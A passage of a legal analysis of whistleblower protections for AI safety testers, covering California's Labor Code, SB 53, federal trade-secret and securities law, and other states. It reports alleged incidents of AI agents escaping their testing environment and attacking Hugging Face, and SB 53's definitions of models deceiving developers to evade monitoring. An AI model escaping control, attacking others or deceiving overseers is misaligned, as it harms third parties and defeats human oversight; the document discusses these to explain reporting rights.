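Talking to a lawyer first could also help. If the company is a large frontier developer, SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the framework may require particular steps after a result like this one. A tester who suspects that managers skipped those steps therefore suspects a legal violation, and can show a lawyer the evidence to find out whether there was one. If the lawyer concludes that the company complied, the conversation should remain immune, but the tester could no longer rely on the same suspicion to send the file to the attorney general. A tester who fears what the model might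 do but doesn't suspect a legal violation has a weaker claim to immunity for showing the lawyer the file, but can still ask for advice without sharing it.

If the tester sent the file to the attorney general in version B, they would have to rely instead on comment c of the Restatement, which favours excusing disclosures relevant to public safety. If the company argued that the DTSA had replaced this older excuse, the tester could answer that the clause on unlawful acts only prevents the immunity from being extended and does not abolish other defences. That argument is reasonable, but relying on it would leave the tester with the same uncertainty that Menell wanted the immunity to remove.

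## Do general whistleblower laws cover a warning about AI safety?

The tester in San Francisco would need a law against retaliation to keep their job after making a report. The first one to check would be section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which applies to employers generally but doesn't protect a report of danger unless it also reports something illegal.

### Who is protected, and for telling whom

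Under the text FindLaw publishes, an employer may not retaliate against an employee who discloses information with "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The employee can tell a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation, and those the employer believes may be about to report one. The company therefore could not lawfully fire the tester to stop them from reporting a suspected crime to the attorney general.

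An employee who is wrong about the law can still be protected. In *Contreras v. Green Thumb*, a worker contacted the state Labor Commissioner's office about his pay, and an official told him the company might be breaking the law. He took the office's guidance on the Equal Pay Act to work and raised the issue, and the company sent him home and eventually dismissed him, according to CDF Labor Law (2025). He had misread the act, which covers only pay gaps due to gender, race or ethnicity. A jury found for him, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because of his mistake. Horvitz & Levy report that the appeal court reversed the judge because a reasonable belief that the employer broke the law is enough, even if mistaken.

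A report can also be protected if the person who receives it already knows the information. Gibson Dunn (2023) describes a bartender who complained to a nightclub's owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. The California Supreme Court held that the section could protect her complaint even though the owner already knew.

The statute expressly rules out the argument that a tester who reports a dangerous result is only doing their job. A federal judge rejected a version of that argument in *Han v. Pfizer*, a case brought by a compliance employee, according to Proskauer's *California federal court grants employer summary judgment despite protected whistleblowing* (2026).

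Courts are stricter about who receives the disclosure. In *Alvarez v. City of Delano* (California Court of Appeal, 2021), a police officer lost partly because he had voiced his suspicions only to an association and its members, whom the statute does not list as recipients. A tester who confides only in fellow testers could have the same problem. The statute does not list journalists or outside evaluators either.

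### Finding a law that the danger breaks

To be protected, an employee who reports a danger must connect it to a law. Advocate's *Protecting whistleblowers* cites two cases, *Love v. Motion Industries* and *Patten*, in which courts rejected claims over safety concerns that had no basis in a statute or rule.

Ashley Gjovik sued Apple for retaliation after complaining about toxic substances and other matters. Early in the case, Apple objected that she had not said which environmental and safety laws it had broken. The judge did not decide whether she had to name them, because she told him at the hearing that she had a list with her, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Her next complaint named the Clean Air Act and many other laws. An AI tester would struggle to name as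 many.

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI is the clearest attempt so far to apply general whistleblower laws to a warning about AI safety. Kim, an engineer who moved to the company's safety team, says he warned managers in January and July 2025 that its chatbot Grok might help people make bombs or biological weapons. He proposed stronger tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), he also found that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups, and sent the legal department a report on this. On 12 September he briefed Elon Musk on the project. Three days later his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him it was "not working out" and fired him. These are allegations. Neither xAI nor SpaceX, which now owns it, had commented when Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reported the suit.

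Kim's lawyers connect the weapons risk to several laws. The most direct is 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), which makes it a federal crime to distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction to someone the distributor knows intends to use it for violence. The complaint asserts that xAI "knew or had reason to know" of such users, a looser test than the statute's. Kim also cites a California provision on the need for guardrails against bioterrorism and discrimination, but it reads more like a statement of policy than a rule a company could break.

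Kim's better argument is probably consumer protection. He says he believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased, and it is much easier to break the law by making a false claim about a product than by building a dangerous one. Since the *Contreras* decision, Kim has to show only that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI violated one of these laws, not that it did.

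An employee of a robot maker can cite more specific rules. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued in November 2025, claiming that the company fired him days after he raised concerns about its humanoid robots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). DigiconAsia reports that he based his claim under section 1102.5 on federal workplace-safety regulations. Those regulations are well suited to a warning about a robot that could injure the people working beside it, but not to one about a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen.

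The tester would have a good claim in version A, where the company has publicly denied the finding and may have deceived its customers. In version B, the tester would have to argue, as Kim does, that releasing the model would break a weapons or consumer law, although the company has not yet released it to anyone. SB 53, which took effect after Kim's dismissal, gives staff at some companies more legal grounds to cite.

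### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for a report. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that employees need only show that the report was a contributing factor in the decision. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. Legislative papers quoted in a memo by the legal-software company Alexi show that lawmakers deliberately chose this demanding standard in 2003.

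Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which Kim also relies on, presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the worker within 90 days of the report, though the employer can rebut that presumption.

Employers still win some of these cases. SHRM's *Terminated employee cannot bring whistleblower retaliation claim to trial* describes how Sacramento County defeated an analyst's claim under the *Lawson* test, and Pfizer won its case after arguing that it had dismissed the employee for poor performance. An AI company could probably cite performance reviews, or a record of the tester opening files they did not need.

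An employee who wins can get their job back, lost pay and compensation for actual losses, according to Advocate's *This is not a race*. The court may also award legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. For many AI staff, that penalty would be trivial compared with the value of their shares. Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

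### When the evidence is a trade secret

Subdivision (g) of section 1102.5 could remove much of this protection. It says the section does not apply to employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of "trade secret information", or to company policies that implement that confidentiality. It makes the same exception for lawyer-client and doctor-patient privilege.

CPUC, the state's utilities regulator, has told whistleblowers that the law does not protect private-sector employees' disclosures that reveal a trade secret. If that is right, the tester could lose protection by sending the prompt file to the attorney general, even in version A. No reported decision seems to settle the question, so the tester and the company would mostly argue over the law's wording.

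The company would argue that trade secrets appear beside two privileges that the law guards closely, which suggests that the legislature meant to guard all three. The tester would reply that the exclusion applies only to employees who violate confidentiality. Showing test results to a manager who is allowed to see them violates nothing, so internal reports like Kim's should be safe. It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers a confidential report to an official about a suspected crime. The DTSA would make the tester immune from trade-secret liability for that report, so it would be odd to call it a violation of trade-secret confidentiality. But the company could answer that the immunity only prevents lawsuits and doesn't protect the tester's job.

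The tester's reading seems better, because the company's would remove protection from the people with the best evidence. The Erhart case gives the tester's reading some indirect support. According to Littler, the judge let public policy override the bank's confidentiality agreement for reports to regulators, and the order on Justia shows that the agreement expressly covered trade secrets. However, that ruling concerned a contract claim, not subdivision (g).

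Suppose the tester sends an official both the one-sentence warning and the prompt file, and the company fires them. The company will say it objected only to the file. The warning alone is probably not a trade secret, so section 1102.5 should still protect the tester for sending it if they suspect a violation. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired the tester for sending the file alone, perhaps by showing that it had fired others for similar leaks. The tester could avoid this dispute by sending only the warning.

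Giving documents to a lawyer is also riskier under section 1102.5 than under the DTSA. *Second shot at anti-SLAPP motion fails in trade secrets dispute* (2017) describes a former beer-company employee who gave documents to his lawyers for a class action. The court held that California's whistleblower protection did not cover the disclosure because he had not gone to a government agency.

### Illinois accepts a danger

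General state whistleblower laws usually require a violation, as two lawyers who represent whistleblowers note in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). Illinois is an exception. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, in force since January 2025, covers a good-faith belief that any activity, policy or practice of the employer poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public.

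The statute does not define "substantial and specific". A finding that one model gives expert help with a biological weapon seems specific enough, but a general fear that AI will end badly probably is not. The company might argue that an unreleased model poses no danger yet. The tester could answer that the danger comes from the company's practices, such as a plan to launch next month or poor protection of the weights.

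The employee can take the warning to a government agency, a court or public body holding a proceeding, a supervisor, an officer or a board member. According to Vedder Price's *Expanded Employee Whistleblower Protections Are in Effect in Illinois*, the 2025 changes added internal reports. They also added reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about the report. Someone at an outside evaluator might occasionally qualify, but the act requires a supervisor to have authority over the employee's work or the power to correct the problem.

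Illinois law protects employees who disclose information or threaten to, and unlike California's, it has no exception for trade secrets. An employee who sues successfully can get their job back, lost pay with 9% interest, legal fees, up to $10,000 in further damages and a $10,000 penalty. The state attorney general can also sue, and retaliation is a misdemeanour.

This would solve most of the tester's problem in version B if the tester worked in Chicago. A company with a single employee in Illinois counts as an employer under the act, but a court would be unlikely to apply the act to someone who worked, made the report and lost the job in San Francisco.

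### Dismissal against public policy

Californians can also sue an employer who dismisses them for a reason that violates a fundamental public policy. Judges developed this claim, but they require the policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation.

The most useful precedent for the tester is *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998). Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) reports that the California Supreme Court upheld the claim of a quality-control inspector whose employer fired him after he complained that it was shipping defective aircraft parts. The policy supporting his claim came from federal safety regulations. An AI tester does similar work, but aviation has detailed safety regulations and AI has very few. Seyfarth also lists *Franklin v. Monadnock* (2007), which relied on a policy of encouraging employees to report credible threats of violence at work.

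Kim also makes this claim, and the California provision on guardrails may help him more here than under section 1102.5, because a statement of policy is hard to violate but is at least evidence of the state's policy. A court would still have to decide that the policy is fundamental and applies to a private company.

The claim has no statutory list of recipients and no subdivision (g), and it allows damages for distress and sometimes punitive damages. But it generally protects employees only from losing their jobs, not from a demotion or a frozen bonus. A judge could also consider how the employee handled the company's secrets, so a leak to a newspaper would be a poor test case.

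### When a safety report is also a securities report

A safety finding can matter to investors because it may delay a launch or bring in regulators. An employee who reports a company for misleading investors about such a finding may have federal protection regardless of state law.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, at 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or shareholder fraud, or a violation of SEC rules. It covers reports to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and can go to court if the department has not decided within 180 days of the complaint. The act does not protect disclosures to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against two auditors Boeing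 had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

The act mainly covers companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, and their consolidated subsidiaries. That now includes Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). SpaceX listed in June, so xAI's staff are probably covered too. Kim lost his job before then, and all his claims are under California law.

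OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June, but a confidential filing does not by itself bring a company under the act. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later put the listing off to 2027, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of that year, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Until it lists, an OpenAI tester who reports a misleading safety claim to a manager will generally have to rely on state law.

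OpenAI's staff may get federal protection by going to the SEC instead. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the agency. It covers private companies as well as listed ones, because they too can defraud the investors who buy their shares. An employee punished for reporting can go straight to court and seek double back pay.

But Dodd-Frank protects only employees who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he was not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank. Since 2020 the SEC's rules have also required the report to be in writing and to come before the retaliation. An OpenAI employee who tells a manager first, as most people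 would, could therefore be fired before Dodd-Frank protects them. A separate SEC rule restricts agreements that would impede reports to the agency.

In version A, if the company is listed, the tester could reasonably believe that the company's false statement about the tests misled shareholders. The tester's case is harder in version B, because silence alone is usually not fraud. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth.

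A listed company must describe its risks to investors, however, so it can rarely stay silent. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue a claim that Google's parent company had described security failures as a possibility when it already knew of one. An AI company might be misleading investors in the same way if it warns that a future model "could" help terrorists after its own tester has found one that does. The tester in version B should therefore read the company's latest filings before concluding that it has broken no law.

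Neither federal act has an exclusion like subdivision (g). Both protect only lawful acts, though, so the company could still object to how the tester got the prompt file.

### Staff who act together

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. It sometimes protects them when they take their complaint to the press, which few other American laws do. The act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and does not protect a person who pursues a purely individual complaint.

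Another reason AI safety warnings usually go unprotected is that the danger is to outsiders. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board found that the act did not protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own working conditions. Testers who complain jointly have a better claim if they object to being punished for reporting results than if they object to the results themselves.

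The act can also limit company secrecy rules. Apple settled with the board in 2025 over several of its workplace policies, according to Gjovik's *Plaintiff's Notice of Pendency* (2025). But the act would probably still allow a rule aimed narrowly at trade secrets.

The table compares the laws and applies each to version B, in which the tester knows of a danger but of no violation.

| Law | What the report must concern | Recipients | The tester in version B |
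|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | A suspected violation of a statute, rule or regulation | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate or correct it | Weak without a law to cite |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | A suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, public proceedings, superiors, board members, some contractors' supervisors | Strong, but probably only for someone working in Illinois |
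| California public-policy claim | A fundamental policy found in existing law | No fixed list; superiors and officials are safest | Uncertain |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Suspected shareholder fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | Possible if a listed company's filings are misleading |
| Dodd-Frank | A suspected securities violation | The SEC, in writing, before any retaliation | Possible if investors were misled, even at a private company |
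| National Labor Relations Act | Employees' shared working conditions | Co-workers, unions, officials, sometimes the press | Weak |

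## What does California's frontier AI law protect?

Unlike section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies who report a danger even if their company has broken no law. The tester in San Francisco has almost exactly the job that SB 53's whistleblower rules describe. But the rules cover few people and few dangers, and they do not expressly stop the company from suing over a trade secret.

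The rules are in sections 1107 and 1107.1 of the Labor Code. They apply to any frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million, called large frontier developers, have some extra duties. Gantt cites estimates that only a few laboratories meet both thresholds, though more probably will soon.

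### Who can report, and to whom

Section 1107.1 protects only a "covered employee". In Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, this means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
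- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that people should be able to report a concern before it ends in such dramatic events. But the definition uses these incidents to describe the employee's job, and does not require one to have happened. The tester's job is to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so the tester should qualify.

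Luskin is right that the definition leaves many people out, including contractors, consultants, external auditors and staff whose work does not directly address these incidents. It is also unclear whether some employees are covered. An engineer who protects the model's weights from theft probably is, and one who trains the model to write better code probably isn't, but one who maintains the monitoring software might or might not be. Coverage depends on an employee's responsibilities rather than their job title, so anyone unsure of their status may benefit from keeping a copy of their job description.

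According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, and whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". The first term seems to mean California's Attorney General, because another part of SB 53 requires the Attorney General to give the state legislature a yearly summary of these reports from January 2027. It is still unclear whether a member of Congress qualifies, so a federal agency would be a safer choice.

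The list in section 1107.1 omits the state's Office of Emergency Services. This could mislead employees, because the same law requires that office to create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Section 1107.1 would not protect a tester who used that channel to warn of a danger. The tester would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency but requires a suspected violation.

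A covered employee's report is exempt from California's public-records law. The attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. These rules should help the tester show that a report was made "in confidence", as the DTSA's immunity requires.

### Reporting a danger

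For one kind of protected report, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work creates a catastrophic risk that poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident to which a model materially contributes could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

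- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The tester's finding fits the first of these closely. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it, so it applies even if nobody outside the company can use the model yet. For example, a thief could take the weights before launch if the company's security is poor. The Labor Code refers to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, while the publication duties in SB 53 mostly concern frontier models. A covered employee can therefore also report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

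The company's best objection is probably that the law excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The company would say the model only repeated what is in textbooks. The tester could answer that the model corrected a particular user's mistakes, which a textbook can't do, but might need the model's actual answers to prove it. However, the prompt file that best shows the danger is also the disclosure most likely to reveal a trade secret.

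Luskin also argues that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material, and that this is nearly impossible. That seems too pessimistic, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it. But the belief has to cover every part of the definition, including the number of victims, which a tester may have no good way to estimate.

The law excludes some serious harms altogether. Gantt gives the example of an employee who discovers that a model creates emotional attachments in its users and contributes to psychotic episodes. Even if thousands of people were affected, they would be harmed one at a time and in none of the three listed ways.

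### Reporting a false statement

The other kind of protected report concerns a developer's violations of SB 53 itself. For example, an employee could report that a large developer skipped a test required by its published safety framework. The law's ban on false statements makes this category much wider than it first appears.

Under California's frontier AI law, frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about how much catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage it. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. An employee who thinks the company is lying about a dangerous test result therefore no longer has to find a consumer-protection or securities law that the lie might break.

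The ban is not expressly limited to public statements, so it could cover a reassurance to a customer, an investor or the Office of Emergency Services. It also covers statements that are misleading without being false. For example, a company might truthfully announce that its model refuses questions about weapons, but omit that the model answers them when the user rephrases.

The law makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception probably covers a spokesperson who says the tests were clean the day before the tester finds otherwise, but probably not a company that repeats the claim a week after its managers have read the tester's report.

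Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk would not face this penalty, but its employees could still report the lie because it violates the law.

An Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 listed false or misleading statements as reportable in their own right. Under the final wording, employees who report such a statement have to know that it violates another part of the law. Developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights, either by posting it at work or by providing it in writing every year. A useful notice would mention false statements, though the law does not specifically require this.

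### Anonymous reports and going to court

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses.

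An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this process, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", which is a higher standard. Someone with a sincere but far-fetched fear could therefore use the process and still be unprotected if the company identified them, which might not be difficult if, for example, only three people ran the test they reported on.

The burden of proof in a retaliation suit is the same as under section 1102.5. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

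The law also lets a covered employee ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. This could matter more than the burden of proof, because cases can take years. Charles Erhart, the bank auditor, waited more than nine years for the final ruling in his. To get the order, the employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from speaking up. The order stays in force if the company appeals. It can't protect the employee from discipline for unrelated conduct, but it might keep the tester employed until their shares vest.

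If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay their legal fees. Luskin criticizes the law for not mentioning back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and for allowing agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. Employees can fill some of these gaps by adding other claims. In version B, where the company has apparently broken no law, the tester might add a claim for dismissal against public policy and cite SB 53 as evidence of the policy.

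### Safe from dismissal but not from a lawsuit

SB 53 covers some reports that the DTSA does not. It protects the tester's job if they report a sufficiently serious danger, even one that breaks no law. The DTSA gives them immunity from suit only if they are reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. In version B, the company could not lawfully fire the tester for sending the prompt file to the attorney general, but it might be able to sue them for it.

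Unlike section 1102.5, section 1107.1 has no express exclusion for trade secrets. The legislature evidently expected some reports to contain them, since it told the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing on a report. But it did not grant immunity from suit, and a state law could not expand the federal immunity.

The tester might argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation. Section 1107.1 does not define "retaliation," so the analysis below is not settled law.

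The tester could cite *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), in which the US Supreme Court held that retaliation under federal discrimination law includes anything that might dissuade a reasonable worker from complaining, even outside the workplace. A claim for several million dollars would dissuade most people. The instruction to consider the effect on other employees also suggests that California's legislature was worried about intimidation in general, not only dismissals.

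The company would have several counterarguments. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), the California Supreme Court took a narrower view of retaliation under the state's discrimination law, requiring a material effect on the terms or conditions of employment. A lawsuit against someone who still has the same job and pay may not have that effect. Companies also have a constitutional right to go to court. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that the federal labour board could not halt a reasonably based lawsuit merely because the employer had filed it to retaliate. And if the company sued under the DTSA in federal court, a California state judge generally could not stop the case.

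The retaliation argument therefore seems strongest against a flimsy claim under California's trade-secret law, perhaps over the one-sentence warning. It is much weaker against a federal claim over the prompt file.

The tester may do better to argue that there was no misappropriation. The company's claim depends on a duty to keep the information secret, but SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents a protected report. If the company could not lawfully require the tester to keep the finding from the attorney general, the tester arguably had no duty to do so. The company would reply that employees owe a duty of confidence even without a contract, and that SB 53 does not mention that duty. Still, the federal court could accept the tester's argument without letting a state law block a federal claim. It would only need to consider state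 law when deciding what the tester had promised to keep secret, and from whom.

### The tester and a colleague

In version A, the company has publicly denied the finding. The tester can report both a danger and a false statement to the attorney general, and should be protected from losing their job for doing so. Because the false statement is a suspected violation of law, the DTSA's immunity should also apply if the report is made in confidence. Both protections would hold even if the company later showed that its statement had been reasonable, as long as the tester had reasonable cause to doubt it.

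In version B, SB 53 should protect the tester's job whether they send the attorney general one sentence, the test scores or the whole prompt file. But only the sentence is fairly safe from a trade-secret suit, so it would be prudent to send only the sentence and tell the attorney general where the file is.

Version B may also become version A. Large frontier developers must summarise such findings when they release a model. If the company omits this one, the tester can report a violation, but by then customers can already use the model, which is the harm the tester wanted to prevent.

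Suppose a colleague who maintains the servers that run the tests sees the same result. This colleague is probably not a covered employee. In version A, they can still report the false statement under section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for staff it does not cover. However, they would face that section's uncertain exception for trade secrets. The DTSA's immunity would apply to them as it does to the tester.

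In version B, neither section would protect the colleague's job if they warned the attorney general. The company could lawfully fire them for it, though it could not lawfully fire the tester for sending the same warning. The colleague could ask the tester to make the report, but section 1107.1 would not protect the colleague if the company fired them for raising the matter.

### Is the law too narrow?

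Gantt and Luskin both want the law to protect more people and cover reports about more kinds of danger. One reason to keep the law narrow is secrecy, and Gantt accepts that legislators have to weigh whistleblowing against companies' legitimate interest in trade secrets. Safety staff already see sensitive results in their work, but a law that protected everyone might encourage employees in other departments to search through test records.

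This is a better reason to limit who can receive reports than to limit who can make them. The server engineer's email would go to the same attorney general, who would have to handle it with the same care. Narrow coverage also gives companies a reason to make as few people as possible formally responsible for safety.

The other defence is political. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, a year before SB 53 passed. Critics had accused the earlier bill of imposing heavy-handed mandates, according to Fisher Phillips. SB 53 passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it. The version in the Assembly analysis would have protected employees generally, so the legislature narrowed the whistleblower rules at some point before the final votes.

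It is hard to tell how much these changes helped. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 37 votes to none, so the final bill drew more opposition there. The changes may have mattered more to the governor than to legislators, or the whistleblower rules may not have been the main obstacle. Narrower mandates on companies seem more likely to explain the bill's success than the definition of a covered employee.

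### California sues OpenAI

A right to report to the attorney general is of little use if the office ignores what it learns. Attorney General Rob Bonta has shown that he will act on dangers from unreleased models. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

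The suit concerns a July incident in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, broken its internal policies, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests.

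OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court has ruled on the allegations.

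OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, so Bonta did not need a whistleblower to learn of it, but he says he still lacks details. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little beyond published material and redacted messages. His office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A covered OpenAI employee who did so would at least be disclosing to a recipient on the list.

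The incident also shows how high the threshold for a danger report is. Evading control and unsupervised cyberattacks are both on the law's list, but a member of OpenAI's safety staff who had noticed in June that agents were escaping would also have needed reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might attack a hospital or a power company next. It would probably have been easier to report that the company's statements about its oversight were misleading.

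### Other states

New York briefly had broader whistleblower rules for AI than California. Its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. In March 2026 the state removed that section and brought the rest of the act closer to SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Staff in New York still have some protection under section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a general whistleblower law that since 2022 has covered workers who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

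Illinois adopted California's approach in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has almost the same definition of a covered employee, the same thresholds for catastrophic risk and the same ban on false statements. The act also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the act protects covered employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, but that only the state attorney general can enforce it.

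A fired tester in Chicago would therefore probably sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act instead. It already covers reports of substantial and specific dangers and is not limited to safety staff. From January 2027, it will also expressly cover good-faith reports that a company has violated the new AI law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Connecticut's rules took effect in October 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), they protect employees whose responsibilities cover catastrophic risks and who report a specific and substantial danger. They also protect anyone who counts as a whistleblower under the state's existing law.

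It is less clear whether SB 53 protects someone who works in another state for a Californian company. Cooley notes that the law has no express territorial limit, but that California courts generally presume the state's laws do not apply outside it. The tester would be wise to ask a lawyer about this before moving to Texas and working remotely.

### Could federal law override SB 53?

The federal government has tried several ways to restrain state AI laws. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might use its powers to override them, and California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing this, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That December, President Trump issued an executive order that provided for possible lawsuits against states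 over the laws he considered most onerous, according to Davis Polk. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws with federal law.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. As of Wilson Sonsini's July 2026 review, there had been no federal challenge to California's or New York's law. The firm thought Illinois's law was more exposed to a challenge because of its audits.

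If Congress did act, the effect on whistleblowers would depend on the statute's wording. A statute that overrode only SB 53's publication duties might leave section 1107.1 in place, because SB 53 provides that the rest of it stays in force if a court strikes down one part. Employees could then still report dangers but would have fewer violations to report. A statute that overrode every state rule specific to AI developers would probably remove section 1107.1 too, leaving the tester with section 1102.5, which applies to employers generally.

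SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the tester were working on a model for the Defense Department, and the contract forbade staff to discuss the results outside the project, the company could argue that the tester had no right to tell California's attorney general.

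## Can a confidentiality agreement forbid a safety disclosure?

The tester in San Francisco has signed an NDA, which the company can try to enforce even if the dangerous test result is not a trade secret. NDAs often cover anything nonpublic that an employee learns at work, which would include even the one-sentence warning.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it is based on public information. Suppose the tester leaves the company, reads its published safety report and writes online that the tests it describes are too weak. The post breaks a promise not to disparage the company, even though it reveals nothing confidential and so does not break the NDA. Truth is a defence to defamation, but usually not to breach of such a promise.

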